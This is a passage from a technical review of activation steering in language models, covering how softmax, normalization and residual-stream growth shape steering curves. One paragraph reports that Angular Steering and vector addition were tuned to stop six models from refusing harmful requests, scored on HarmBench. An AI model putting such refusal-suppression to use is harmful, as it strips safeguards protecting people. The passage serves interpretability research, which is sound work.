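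They took the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200 and traced each one's probability back to α = 0. Most of the probabilities had a single peak, and a few rose throughout. This held when they steered only the last token, when they built the vector from an opposite concept instead of from unrelated text, and when they used ten texts on each side instead of 500. The choice of tokens does not seem to explain the peaks, since choosing the most probable tokens at high strength should favour those whose probability is still rising.

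The tokens that came to dominate were usually related to the target concept. Steering towards evil raised "terror" and "murderous", and steering towards math raised "algebra" and "Pythagorean". At early layers, the tokens that peaked or dominated were less often related to the concept. Most of the plotted tokens belong to the target concept, so the main curves are a weaker test of the claim that off-target tokens peak first.

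If the effect came only from softmax acting on logits that change in a straight line, the tokens that dominate at high strength should be the ones with the largest slopes M, calculated from the two sets of texts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that this holds when they steer the final layer but generally fails at intermediate layers. Other mechanisms could also produce a single peak in a token's probability. The evidence for the theory's mechanism is therefore good at the last layer, but in the middle layers, where people usually steer, it is mostly that the observed curves resemble the predicted ones.

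They measured concept probability with the judged completions described earlier. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but in the appendix they call the prediction only "partially verified (more often true than false)". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and lying gave messier curves than joy. For some layers and concepts, the most likely token over a range of α was a dash or a full stop, and the output degenerated into punctuation.

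Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a different deviation, in which the share of texts judged evil rose early, dipped and rose again as the steering strength increased. Much of the early rise came from the judge wrongly counting texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and most of it disappeared when the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to exclude such cases. The fix is plausible, although they wrote the new instructions after seeing the unwanted curve. Two other instruction-tuned judges gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model used as a judge gave unreliable labels.

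The original instructions also counted a completion if it contained any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. This helps explain why these curves mostly level off at the top, while curves from sweeps that also require coherence, such as the one by Cao and colleagues, come back down.

### Where measured log-odds are straight

If softmax were the only source of nonlinearity, the log-odds between two fixed answers would change linearly with steering strength at every strength. In experiments, the relationship is linear over a limited range.

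Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in the model's prior belief that it should behave like some persona. Examples in the prompt then act as evidence for the persona. In their model the two simply add up:

log-odds of the persona = aα + b + γN^κ

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting point, and the exponent κ makes each further example count for less. They fit a, b, γ and κ to data.

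The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples of the persona's answers. The probability of the persona's answer followed an S-curve in α between −3 and 3 for the first three sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, as expected if the log-odds change linearly with α. Between −1 and 1, the probability itself also changed roughly linearly. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

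The additive model also accounts for the dependence on the starting point. With many examples in the prompt, the probability is near its maximum at every strength in the range, so steering changes it little. With an intermediate number of examples, a small change in α can move the probability past 50%. The fitted equation's predictions of how many examples are needed to reach 50% had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers.

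These correlations are weaker evidence for a straight line than they look. Some of the agreement comes from the examples rather than from steering. Of the 33 strengths tested, 21 lay between −1 and 1, where a slight curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues also limited the main analysis to the range in which the persona's probability changes in only one direction, and they fitted averages over many prompts.

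Averaging probabilities across prompts before converting to log-odds can give the wrong slope. Suppose each unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds for every prompt, and half the prompts start at −4 and half at 0. The average probabilities at α = 0, 1 and 2 are 26%, 50% and 74%. The log-odds of these averages rise in a straight line, but by only 1.05 per unit, about half the correct slope. Between α = 2 and α = 3, they rise by 1.7.

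The law fails beyond the chosen range of strengths. At high strength, the average probability of the persona's answer converged to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The strength at which this happened varied between question sets. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The 50% average is hard to interpret because "Yes" is the persona's answer to half of the questions and "No" to the other half. The model could be giving both answers equal probability on every question, or it could be giving the same answer to all of them. A direct push on the logits would produce the second result because, leaving normalization aside, it shifts "Yes" relative to "No" by the same amount per unit of α on every question. That moves the model towards the persona's answer on half of the questions and away from it on the rest. The shift towards the persona's answer at moderate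 strength therefore probably depends on later layers, which combine the vector with the question. If so, the straight line in the log-odds is an empirical finding about how those layers respond to a modest push, and the softmax does not guarantee it.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured log-odds over a wider range. They used pairs of complete answers to the same question, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and tracked the difference in their log-probabilities on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As strength increased, the log-odds first changed roughly linearly, then curved, then flattened out. The same three stages appeared when they scaled a fine-tuned change to the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

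Softmax can explain some of the bend in the log-probability difference between two complete answers, but not the flattening. The softmax denominator cancels for two tokens at the same position, but the words of two complete answers follow different contexts, so the denominators at later positions don't cancel. If the logits are linear in α, though, every token's log-probability approaches a straight line as α grows. The difference between the two answers then also approaches a straight line, which is flat only if the answers' slopes happen to be equal. A plateau in many settings therefore suggests a cause earlier in the network.

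Xu and colleagues fitted a curve based on the idea that the flattening occurs because activations move away from the region the model was trained on. For steering vectors, the curve explained between 93% and 99% of the variation in log-odds. But it has up to nine adjustable parameters and the data are smooth, so the close fit is much stronger evidence for the curve's shape than for the explanation behind it.

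Theories also differ on what happens to concepts that nobody is trying to steer. In the framework of Park and colleagues, adding a concept's vector should leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* includes this condition in its definition of a concept direction. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, off-target concepts rise, fall or disappear. The theories may differ partly because they measure different things. If Park and colleagues' condition concerns the choice between two words, such as "king" and "queen", that choice can stay the same while both words lose probability to the rest of the vocabulary. If "okay" in the earlier example had a rival with a constant logit of 4, "okay" would remain 2.7 times as likely as its rival at every α, even as both probabilities approached zero. Taimeskhanov and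 colleagues add that concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector may well stay constant, while those entangled with it need not.

### From token probabilities to judged text

A judge reads a text of perhaps 200 tokens, and the model samples each token separately. Suppose each token has a small chance q of being a failure, such as a stray symbol or the start of a loop. If failures are independent and a single failure spoils the text, the chance that a text of n tokens is spoiled is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

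| Failure chance per token | Text of 20 tokens | Text of 200 tokens | Text of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |

Each row adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of failure per token, so a model whose log-odds rise in a straight line with α moves from one row to the next at equal steps of α. At 200 tokens, raising the failure chance per token from 0.05% to 1.1% raises the share of spoiled texts from 10% to 90%. The same increase in α would be almost invisible on a plot of token probabilities but would appear as a steep rise on a plot of judged texts.

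The cliff is only moderately steeper than an ordinary S-curve. Going from 10% to 90% takes 3.1 units of per-token log-odds, compared with 4.4 for a single yes-or-no choice. Length mainly shifts the curve to lower strengths. Every tenfold increase in length moves it down one row of the table, so the same α can look safe on short answers and ruin long ones.

Real failures are not independent, because a broken token becomes part of the context for everything after it. One failure can make the next more likely, as in a loop of repeated words. A model may also recover from an odd word, or a judge may overlook it. The arithmetic shows that a sharp drop in judged coherence doesn't require a sudden change inside the model, but not that any particular drop arose this way. If the responses in the sweep by Cao and colleagues had been 200 tokens long, failure chances per token of 0.8% at α = 3 and 2.2%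 at α = 5 would have been enough to produce the loss of coherence they recorded.

The same multiplication applies to the behaviour the operator wants. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge accepted a text with a single word linked to the concept. If such words have a 1% chance at each position, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one. The judged concept probability can therefore be near its maximum while the probability of concept words at each position, the quantity in Theorem 3.6, is still near its minimum. An S-shaped curve for the judged texts is consistent with the theorem, but the two curves may rise at different steering strengths.

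Sampling can also hide a change completely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that concept tokens may gain probability but remain too rare to appear in the samples, and suggest that this is one reason why measured off-target concepts can look constant. For example, if the share of texts showing a behaviour rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, its log-odds rise by 2.3. Even at the higher rate, an experimenter who draws 384 completions, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did at each strength, would see no instance about two times in three.

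The sampling rule also changes the curve. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the slope of every logit, so the probabilities respond twice as fast to α. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most likely token, the response becomes a series of steps. The three-word example would produce "okay" below α = 2, "happy" between 2 and 3, and "ecstatic" above 3, even though all three probabilities change smoothly. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest, so a token never appears until its probability is large enough for it to be kept. If the nucleus covers 90% of the probability, "happy" could appear at α = 0 but "ecstatic" could not. The same model steered with the same vector can therefore show a gradual curve under one sampling setting and a threshold under another.

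## How normalization turns an added vector into a rotation

Xu and colleagues found on two models that log-odds flatten at high strength. Normalization can explain this flattening, though softmax does not. Each layer of a pre-norm transformer receives a rescaled copy of the activation, and the rescaling discards the activation's length. An added vector therefore changes a layer's input only by rotating the activation, and the activation can rotate no further than the direction of the added vector.

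### What normalization keeps and what it discards

RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = ‖h‖/√d

Here d is the number of entries, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g is the gain, a list of learned numbers, one per entry. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) note in *Angular Steering*. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean μ of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation σ:

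LayerNorm(h)_j = g_j (h_j − μ)/σ + b_j

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) gives this formula without the learned gain g and shift b. RMSNorm drops the additive adjustments and keeps only the scaling, as *Transformers without Tears* (2019) explains.

Multiplying h by 10 multiplies the top and the bottom of either fraction by 10, so the result stays the same. For example, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into about (0.85, 1.13), leaving the gain aside. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) points out that for LayerNorm this is exact only when ε is zero. (ε is a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero, and it hardly matters for activations of ordinary size.)

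RMSNorm rescales every activation to length √d before applying its gain, so two activations that point in the same direction give the next layer the same input, even if one is a hundred times longer.

### How far the activation turns

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) splits each activation into its length and direction. It describes the direction by the concept score c, the cosine between the activation and the steering direction s. The effect of steering on c follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

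Before steering, the activation has a component c‖h‖ along s and a component √(1 − c²)‖h‖ perpendicular to it. Adding αv adds α‖v‖ = ρ‖h‖ along s and leaves the perpendicular part alone. The new component along s is (c + ρ)‖h‖, and the new length is

‖h + αv‖ = ‖h‖ √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

Dividing one by the other gives the new concept score:

c_new = (c + ρ) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

If the activation starts perpendicular to s, so that c = 0, it turns through an angle of arctan ρ.

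| Relative strength ρ | Angle turned (c = 0) | New concept score | Length compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.97 | 4.12 |

Up to about ρ = 0.5, the angle of rotation is nearly proportional to strength. Beyond that the angle grows more slowly, and doubling ρ from 2 to 4 adds less than 13°. No finite strength rotates the activation by 90°. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses a linear formula to approximate the effect of steering through LayerNorm and notes that the neglected terms grow with the square of the shift, so the formula is reliable only for small shifts. In the table, the linear estimate of the angle is 0.3% too high at ρ = 0.1 and 27% too high at ρ = 1.

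Solving the formula for ρ gives the strength needed to reach a chosen concept score γ:

ρ = γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c

Aparin and Gaintseva use this to pick a separate coefficient for each token. If a token starts at c = 0, reaching a score of 0.5 requires ρ = 0.58, reaching 0.9 requires 2.1, and reaching 0.99 requires 7. When they instead used one α for all tokens, tuned so that the average score hit a target, the scores of individual tokens varied widely because tokens differ in both ‖h‖ and c.

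A sweep that uses the same ρ for every token removes one of these two differences. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the added vector to each token's own length, so all tokens with the same starting score turn by the same angle. It varies ρ from 0 to 1, which turns a token starting at c = 0 by up to 45°, and 26.6° of that turn happens by ρ = 0.5.

### Activations that start out pointing away

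The angle changes at a rate of √(1 − c²)/(1 + 2cρ + ρ²) per unit of ρ. The denominator is the square of the activation's relative length. The activation is shortest at ρ = −c, where the addition cancels its component along s, so a given small increase in ρ turns it most there.

For c ≥ 0, this point lies at zero or negative strength, so steering towards s turns the activation fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. For c < 0, the turning speeds up and then slows down. The table compares the concept scores of two activations at equal steps of ρ.

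| ρ | Starting at c = 0 | Starting at c = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | −0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The second column only flattens. The third is an S, with its steepest part around ρ = 0.8.

The S shape is noticeable only when the activation points well away from s. At ρ = 0 the turning rate is 1 − c² times its peak, which is 99% for c = −0.1, 75% for c = −0.5 and 36% for c = −0.8. For cosines near zero, the geometry therefore produces saturation but no threshold. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so small cosines are the default, but they are not guaranteed. Vu and Nguyen found that in Qwen 2.5 7B, activations from harmful and harmless prompts lie on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. Steering harmless prompts towards refusal therefore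 starts from a negative c, and how negative it is determines whether the curve has a visible slow start.

### The same geometry in the log-odds

The final normalization applies this rotation to the logits directly. Suppose the operator steers after the last block, so that only the final RMSNorm and the unembedding remain. Let a be the unsteered log-odds of token A against token B. Let b be the log-odds the model would give if the final activation were the steering vector alone. Then

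log(P(A)/P(B)) = (a + ρb) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

Without the denominator, this would be a straight line in ρ. The table gives its values for three invented prompts, all with c = 0.

| ρ | a = −4, b = 4 | a = 4, b = 2 | a = 3, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| very large | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

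In the first case, steering reverses the model's preference, and the log-odds then level off. In the second, the vector favours A, yet strong steering leaves A less favoured than no steering does. This is because the prompt already favoured A more strongly than the vector does, and a large addition outweighs the prompt's contribution. The log-odds peak at ρ = b/a, which is 0.5 here. So normalization alone can make even the log-odds between a fixed pair of tokens rise and then fall, which softmax cannot do.

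The third case fits a result from Kelkar and colleagues. Their random vectors lowered Qwen's average log-odds of agreeing with the user at both +200 and −200. A random vector has no tendency to favour either answer, so b is close to zero and the formula gives the same fall in both directions. If the final normalization were the whole cause, a ρ of about 1 at the end of the network would shrink the initial log-odds of 3.00 by roughly the measured amounts, 0.76 and 1.10. A ρ of 1 is a very large push, and the response of later layers could also have contributed.

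### The limit at very large strength

When a steering vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers respond to it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that as the strength grows, the logits still tend to those of the normalized steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. The argument has four steps.

1. The activation after the last block is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of the updates that the blocks after the steered layer write.
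2. Attention and the feed-forward networks compute these updates from normalized vectors, which keep a limited size however large α becomes. Inputs of limited size give outputs of limited size. The network has a finite number of blocks, so R(α) stays below some fixed bound.
3. Normalization ignores length, so dividing the activation by a positive α first makes no difference:

 norm(h + αv + R(α)) = norm(v + (h + R(α))/α)

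4. As α grows, (h + R(α))/α shrinks to zero. The normalized activation tends to norm(v), and the logits tend to norm(v)·W, where W collects the unembedding vectors.

For large negative α, the same steps give norm(−v)·W. The prompt influences the output only through h and R(α), and both become negligible next to αv. The proof requires v to be non-zero at every token position. For LayerNorm, the entries of v must also not all be equal, because subtracting their mean would then leave zero.

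The proposition gives the limit of a sweep over α, but not how large α must be to get close to it. That depends on the length of everything else in the stream at the end of the network. If that length is 300, the rest of the stream is perpendicular to v, and v has length 10, then the final activation is still 45° away from v at α = 30 and 5.7° away at α = 300. If the operator rescales the activation to its original length after the addition, as Eshraghi and colleagues did, the proof does not apply, because the steering vector no longer outgrows the later updates.

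Unlike in the simplified theory without normalization, the logits settle at finite values, and so do the log-odds between any two tokens. Every token therefore keeps some probability, although a few may dominate. This is enough to produce the plateau that Xu and colleagues measured, but their plateau may have had another cause.

Prompt-independent output could also explain the 50% average that Bigelow and colleagues found at high strength, because a model that gives the same "Yes" or "No" answer to every question matches the persona half of the time. To test this, one could check whether the answers to different questions become identical at high strength.

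Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the limit by measuring the model's cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text at different steering strengths. The cross-entropy stopped changing at large positive and negative α, as it must once the model makes the same prediction after every context. This is indirect evidence, because cross-entropy could in principle level off while the predictions still varied with the prompt. Comparing the output distributions for unrelated prompts would test the proposition more directly.

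### Is adding a vector the same as rotating the activation?

If layers respond only to an activation's direction, an operator could rotate the activation by a chosen angle instead of choosing a coefficient. Vu and Nguyen proposed such a method, Angular Steering, and claim that vector addition is a special case of rotation. They split h into a part along s and a perpendicular part, add α along s and normalize the sum. The resulting vector has a fixed length and a smaller angle to s, so a rotation in the plane containing h and s would also produce it. Addition can only turn the activation toward s, so the rotation is always less than 180°. Directional ablation, which deletes the component along s, corresponds to a rotation that leaves the activation at 90° to s.

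For a layer whose input passes through RMSNorm, the equivalence is exact, because the activation after addition points the same way as the rotated one and the two are identical once normalized. Vu and Nguyen also tuned addition and rotation separately, both in the plane of h and s, to stop six models from refusing harmful requests. Each model's HarmBench score was the same under the two methods, for example 0.875 on Qwen 2.5 7B. This supports the equivalence at the best setting of each method but does not show that the two agree at every strength.

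The first limit of this equivalence is that addition turns each activation in its own plane, the one containing that activation and s, and by an angle that depends on the activation's length and starting score. No single rotation does this for all tokens. Angular Steering uses one fixed plane for all tokens, spanned by the refusal direction and a second direction that captures how the refusal direction varies across layers. A rotation in a fixed plane changes only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. If this part has a tenth of the activation's length, the concept score cannot exceed 0.1, and the whole activation turns by at most 11.5°. Addition reaches the same score at ρ of about 0.1 and can raise it much further.

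This complicates Vu and Nguyen's argument for the fixed plane. They rotated activations through the full circle in both kinds of plane and measured the perplexity of the generated text under the unsteered model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the highest perplexity was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the per-activation plane, compared with 2.6 without steering. The other five models also had a higher maximum in the per-activation plane. Vu and Nguyen conclude that the per-activation plane overlaps with unrelated features, so rotating in it disturbs them. However, the same angle setting probably changes the activation much less in the fixed plane, which could explain some of the difference.

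Another limit comes from the parts of normalization that are more than a division by length. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and both versions multiply by a learned gain, which Vu and Nguyen describe as stretching the sphere of normalized activations into a fixed ellipsoid. The angle formula survives this with different inputs. After the subtraction and the gain, the layer's input points along

g ⊙ (h − mean of h) + α g ⊙ (v − mean of v)

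The normalization layer's learned gain g multiplies each coordinate, so under RMSNorm the layer's input points along g⊙h + α(g⊙v). LayerNorm also subtracts the means of h and v and adds a shift b, which is left aside here. The result is again one vector plus a multiple of another, so its direction follows the same formula, with c and ρ computed from the two transformed vectors. These values can differ a great deal from the raw ones. In two dimensions, take h = (1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), which are perpendicular, and a gain of (2, 1). The transformed vectors are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), whose cosine is −0.6, so an activation that seems to start at c = 0 would give a mildly S-shaped curve for this layer. Each layer has its own gain, so the same α turns the input by a different angle in each. The gain also makes the length of the layer's input vary with its direction, so the change is not a pure rotation.

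Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that RMSNorm in practice only stabilizes the lengths of activations, so they call addition an approximate rotation. *Selective Steering* (2026) disputes that the implementation of Angular Steering preserves length.

### The skip connection keeps the length

Addition differs from rotation only in the residual stream, which keeps its full length because the skip connection bypasses the layer's normalization.

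Take an activation h and a longer one, βh, that points the same way, with β greater than 1. Since norm(βh) = norm(h), the next attention or feed-forward step writes the same update F in both cases. The stream then becomes h + F in the first case, and in the second

βh + F = β(h + F/β)

This vector points in the direction h would have after an update β times smaller. The same update therefore turns a longer activation less. If F is perpendicular to h and a fifth as long, it turns h by 11.3°, 2h by 5.7° and 4h by 2.9°. The update is exactly the same for only one step, because the feed-forward network reads the stream after attention has written to it, and by then the two streams point in slightly different directions.

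Figliolia and Millidge (2026) use this argument in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* to explain why late layers have little influence, since the residual stream tends to get longer with depth. They add that a layer can match its output only to the typical length, because normalization removes the length of each token's vector from the layer's input.

Steering by addition changes the activation's length, as the angle table shows. Starting from c = 0, an addition at ρ = 1 makes the activation 1.41 times as long, and one at ρ = 2 makes it 2.24 times as long. An update that would have turned the unsteered activation by 11.3° turns these longer activations by 8.0° and 5.1°, respectively. A rotation to the same direction would leave the length unchanged, so the update would keep its full effect. Addition therefore makes the steered direction harder for later layers to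 undo, and it also weakens their other contributions, such as information about the prompt.

A negative starting score can reverse this effect. An activation that starts at c = −0.8 shrinks to 0.6 times its original length at ρ = 0.8, and the same update would turn it by 18.4°. At moderate strengths, steering against an existing tendency can therefore make the activation more sensitive to later layers.

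Two activations with the same concept score can therefore produce different text if their lengths differ, and Aparin and Gaintseva found large differences in perplexity at matched scores.

### Freezing the scale

An experimenter could measure how much normalization contributes to the curvature by freezing its scale. They would first run the model without steering and record the divisor RMS(h) at each token and layer, then run it with steering but reuse the recorded divisors. Each layer would then receive (h + αv)/RMS(h), which changes linearly with α. The rescaling would account for any curvature that disappeared, and attention, the feed-forward networks or softmax would account for the rest. Freezing only the final normalization would test the log-odds formula above.

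*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested a frozen scale while deleting parts of the activations. The experiment set four selected entries to zero at the input of each full-attention layer. In one version, normalization computed its divisor from the remaining entries, and in the other it kept the divisor from before the deletion. In a model with 340 million parameters, the average score on four benchmarks was 28.9% without deletion, 4.5% with ordinary normalization and 15.2% with the frozen divisor. Rescaling therefore caused part of the damage in this model, but much of it remains unexplained. In a larger model, freezing the divisor lowered the score instead. These numbers do not carry over to steering, which usually lengthens the activation, whereas deleting entries shortens it, but they show that rescaling can have a large effect of its own.

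In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time, each at a different layer, to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 raised accuracy less than those at neighbouring layers, and the researchers traced the shortfall to the normalization at the input of layer 25. Saturation could explain this, since extra length has little effect once the activation has turned most of the way. So could a gain in the normalization that suppresses the entries the vector relies on. A badly chosen coefficient is an unlikely cause, because training could make each vector as long as it needed to be.

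Freezing the divisor can also give the next layer inputs of a kind that never occurs in training. At ρ = 4 and c = 0, the input would be 4.1 times its usual length. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that replacing the divisors in all of GPT-2's layers with constant averages at once broke the model beyond repair, while freezing them a few at a time and fine-tuning along the way brought the prediction error back to roughly its original value. The steering test would disrupt the model less than this at low strength, because each token would keep its own unsteered divisor and the model would behave normally at α = 0. At high strength, the oversized inputs could themselves cause a breakdown in the frozen run, so the comparison would be most informative at moderate ρ, where the unfrozen curve has begun to bend and the text is still coherent.

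## Why the same coefficient is strong in one layer and weak in another

The longer an activation is, the less an added vector changes its direction. In most transformers the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer, and at a given layer its length differs between models and between tokens. The same vector with the same coefficient can therefore have a large effect in one place and a negligible one in another.

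### How fast the stream grows

In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, a typical token's residual stream activation gets about 4.5% longer per layer between layers 5 and 41, ending up about five times as long. Activations in several other model families also grow by a steady percentage over long runs of layers. In the smallest GPT-2 models, however, the growth accelerates, and in some models activations get shorter again over part of the network.

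*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports exponential growth, with a mean length of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31 for Llama 3.2 1B. That model has only 16 layers, so either the model name or the layer number must be wrong. The numbers may come from one of the paper's 32-layer models, in which case the growth would be about 16% per layer.

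Even then, steady growth would give a length of 80 to 90 in the middle of the network. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a mean length of 11.6 for its steering experiments at the middle layers of Llama 1B and Llama 8B. Most of the growth may happen late in the network, or Liu and colleagues may have included the first token of each text in their averages. That token's vector is extremely long in Llama models, and Luo and colleagues leave it out. The hundredfold increase is therefore good evidence that the stream grows, but not a reliable growth rate for ordinary tokens.

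### Why it grows

If a layer adds an update F to the stream h, the new length follows from

‖h + F‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·F + ‖F‖²

Liu and colleagues derive exponential growth from this formula, but their derivation requires the update F to be the same fraction of the stream h at every layer. Addition alone does not guarantee that. If all updates were equally long and perpendicular to the stream, the stream would grow only with the square root of their number. To grow the stream by a steady 4.5% per layer, a perpendicular update has to be about 30% as long as the stream, so later updates must be longer in absolute terms. Accounts differ on why a trained model would make longer updates in later layers.

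One explanation is that normalization makes old information hard to delete. Suppose the stream has length 200 and contains an outdated feature of length 50. To delete it, a layer must write −50 along the feature's direction. If the stream and the feature were both twice as long, the layer would receive the same normalized input, so it would again write −50 and leave half the feature in place. It is easier to outweigh the feature by writing new information at greater length, which makes everything older relatively smaller, whatever its exact size.

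In GPT-2-XL, the attention weights that determine the size of the output grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Random inputs of a standard size also produce larger feed-forward outputs in later layers, at least from layer 30 to 43. The growth is therefore at least partly built into the weights. The reason training produced such weights is still a guess.

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues argue in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (2025) that later layers write longer updates to have any influence. A hundred independent updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 10, so the next layer needs an update of about that length to overwrite the total. They suggest that the extra length comes from the learned gain in each block's normalization, because regularization keeps the other weights small. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter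 model, the deeper layers came to receive longer inputs.

They also trained a design that keeps the stream's length roughly under control, and report that it learned up to 40% faster than a standard GPT. This suggests that a model doesn't need the growth to predict text well. The overwriting argument isn't literally true of GPT-2-XL, though, because if every layer wrote a perpendicular update as long as the stream, the length would grow by 41% per layer, not 4.5%.

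*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) treats the stream's growth as the default result of adding updates together. In an untrained model, every attention or feed-forward step adds an update of the same expected length, so as the stream gets longer, each update is a smaller fraction of it. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most models use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The penalty often exempts the normalization gain, so the mechanism that Franke and colleagues propose is still possible.

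Their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems, fit this account better than the GPT-2-XL results do. The stream grew rapidly and the updates more slowly. Relative to the stream, the updates stayed about the same size through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

They also measured the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream it was added to. After the first few layers, the cosine was negative for most layers in the first half, meaning their updates partly erased what was already there. In the second half it turned positive, so the updates strengthened the existing contents. This counts against the idea that normalization makes cancellation impractical. In Llama models, token vectors at a given layer mostly have similar lengths, so a layer can learn roughly how much to subtract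 without seeing the length of each one.

Partial erasure can also stop the stream's length from growing. An update 30% as long as the stream adds 4.4% to its length if the two are perpendicular, and nothing if the cosine between them is −0.15.

### Adding a vector early or late

In a model with GPT-2-XL's growth rate, the residual stream becomes 3.7 times as long over 30 layers. Suppose an operator adds a vector 20% as long as the stream. If no layer in between amplifies or erases it, the vector keeps its full length, but 30 layers later it is only about 5% as long as the stream (0.2 / 3.7). On its own, it would turn the activation by about 11° where it was added but by only about 3° at the later layer.

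The table extends the example to other layers. The stream has length 100 at layer 10 and grows by 4.5% per layer. In the second and third columns, the operator adds a vector of length 20 regardless of layer, and in the last two, the operator adds one 20% as long as the stream at that layer.

| Layer where the vector is added | Relative strength there, length 20 | Relative strength at layer 40 | Length needed for a relative strength of 20% | Relative strength at layer 40 |
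|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 5.3% | 20 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 12.9% | 5.3% | 31 | 8.3% |
| 30 | 8.3% | 5.3% | 48 | 12.9% |
| 40 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 75 | 20% |

If the vector's length is fixed, its direct contribution at layer 40 is the same wherever it is added. Adding it earlier has a stronger effect only because it rotates the residual stream more, which changes the updates from the layers in between. If its length is instead fixed relative to the stream's, adding it later makes a larger direct contribution at the end, but it can change the updates of fewer layers.

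The response of those layers can easily outweigh the dilution. If each layer added 4.5% of the vector's current component in the same direction, the component would grow as fast as the stream and keep its relative strength. If each layer removed 4.5%, the relative strength after 30 layers would be about 1.3%, compared with 5.3% from dilution alone.

Measurements by Csordás and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's effect depends on the layer where it is added. In Llama 3.1 70B, a vector added early passes through many layers that tend to erase the contents of the residual stream, while one added halfway passes through layers that tend to strengthen them. But the cosines describe the whole stream during ordinary text, so a layer could erase most of the stream while amplifying the steered direction.

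Another experiment skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates far more than skipping one in the second half. A second version skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

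If steering behaves like skipping a layer, a vector added late mainly affects the prediction at the token where it is added, while a vector added early can also change how the model processes later tokens. This is one reason to expect a late vector to need a larger relative strength or to be added at every token. The comparison is rough, because skipping a layer removes an update that the model normally relies on, whereas steering adds a vector.

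Liu and colleagues conclude from the growth in the stream's length that interventions at earlier layers can reshape it effectively. Their own intervention was a penalty on the activations during fine-tuning, not steering, and it worked best on layers between 30% and 50% of the way through the network. It did less well on layers between 10% and 30%, so an early layer is not necessarily the best place to intervene just because the stream is short there.

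### Differences between models

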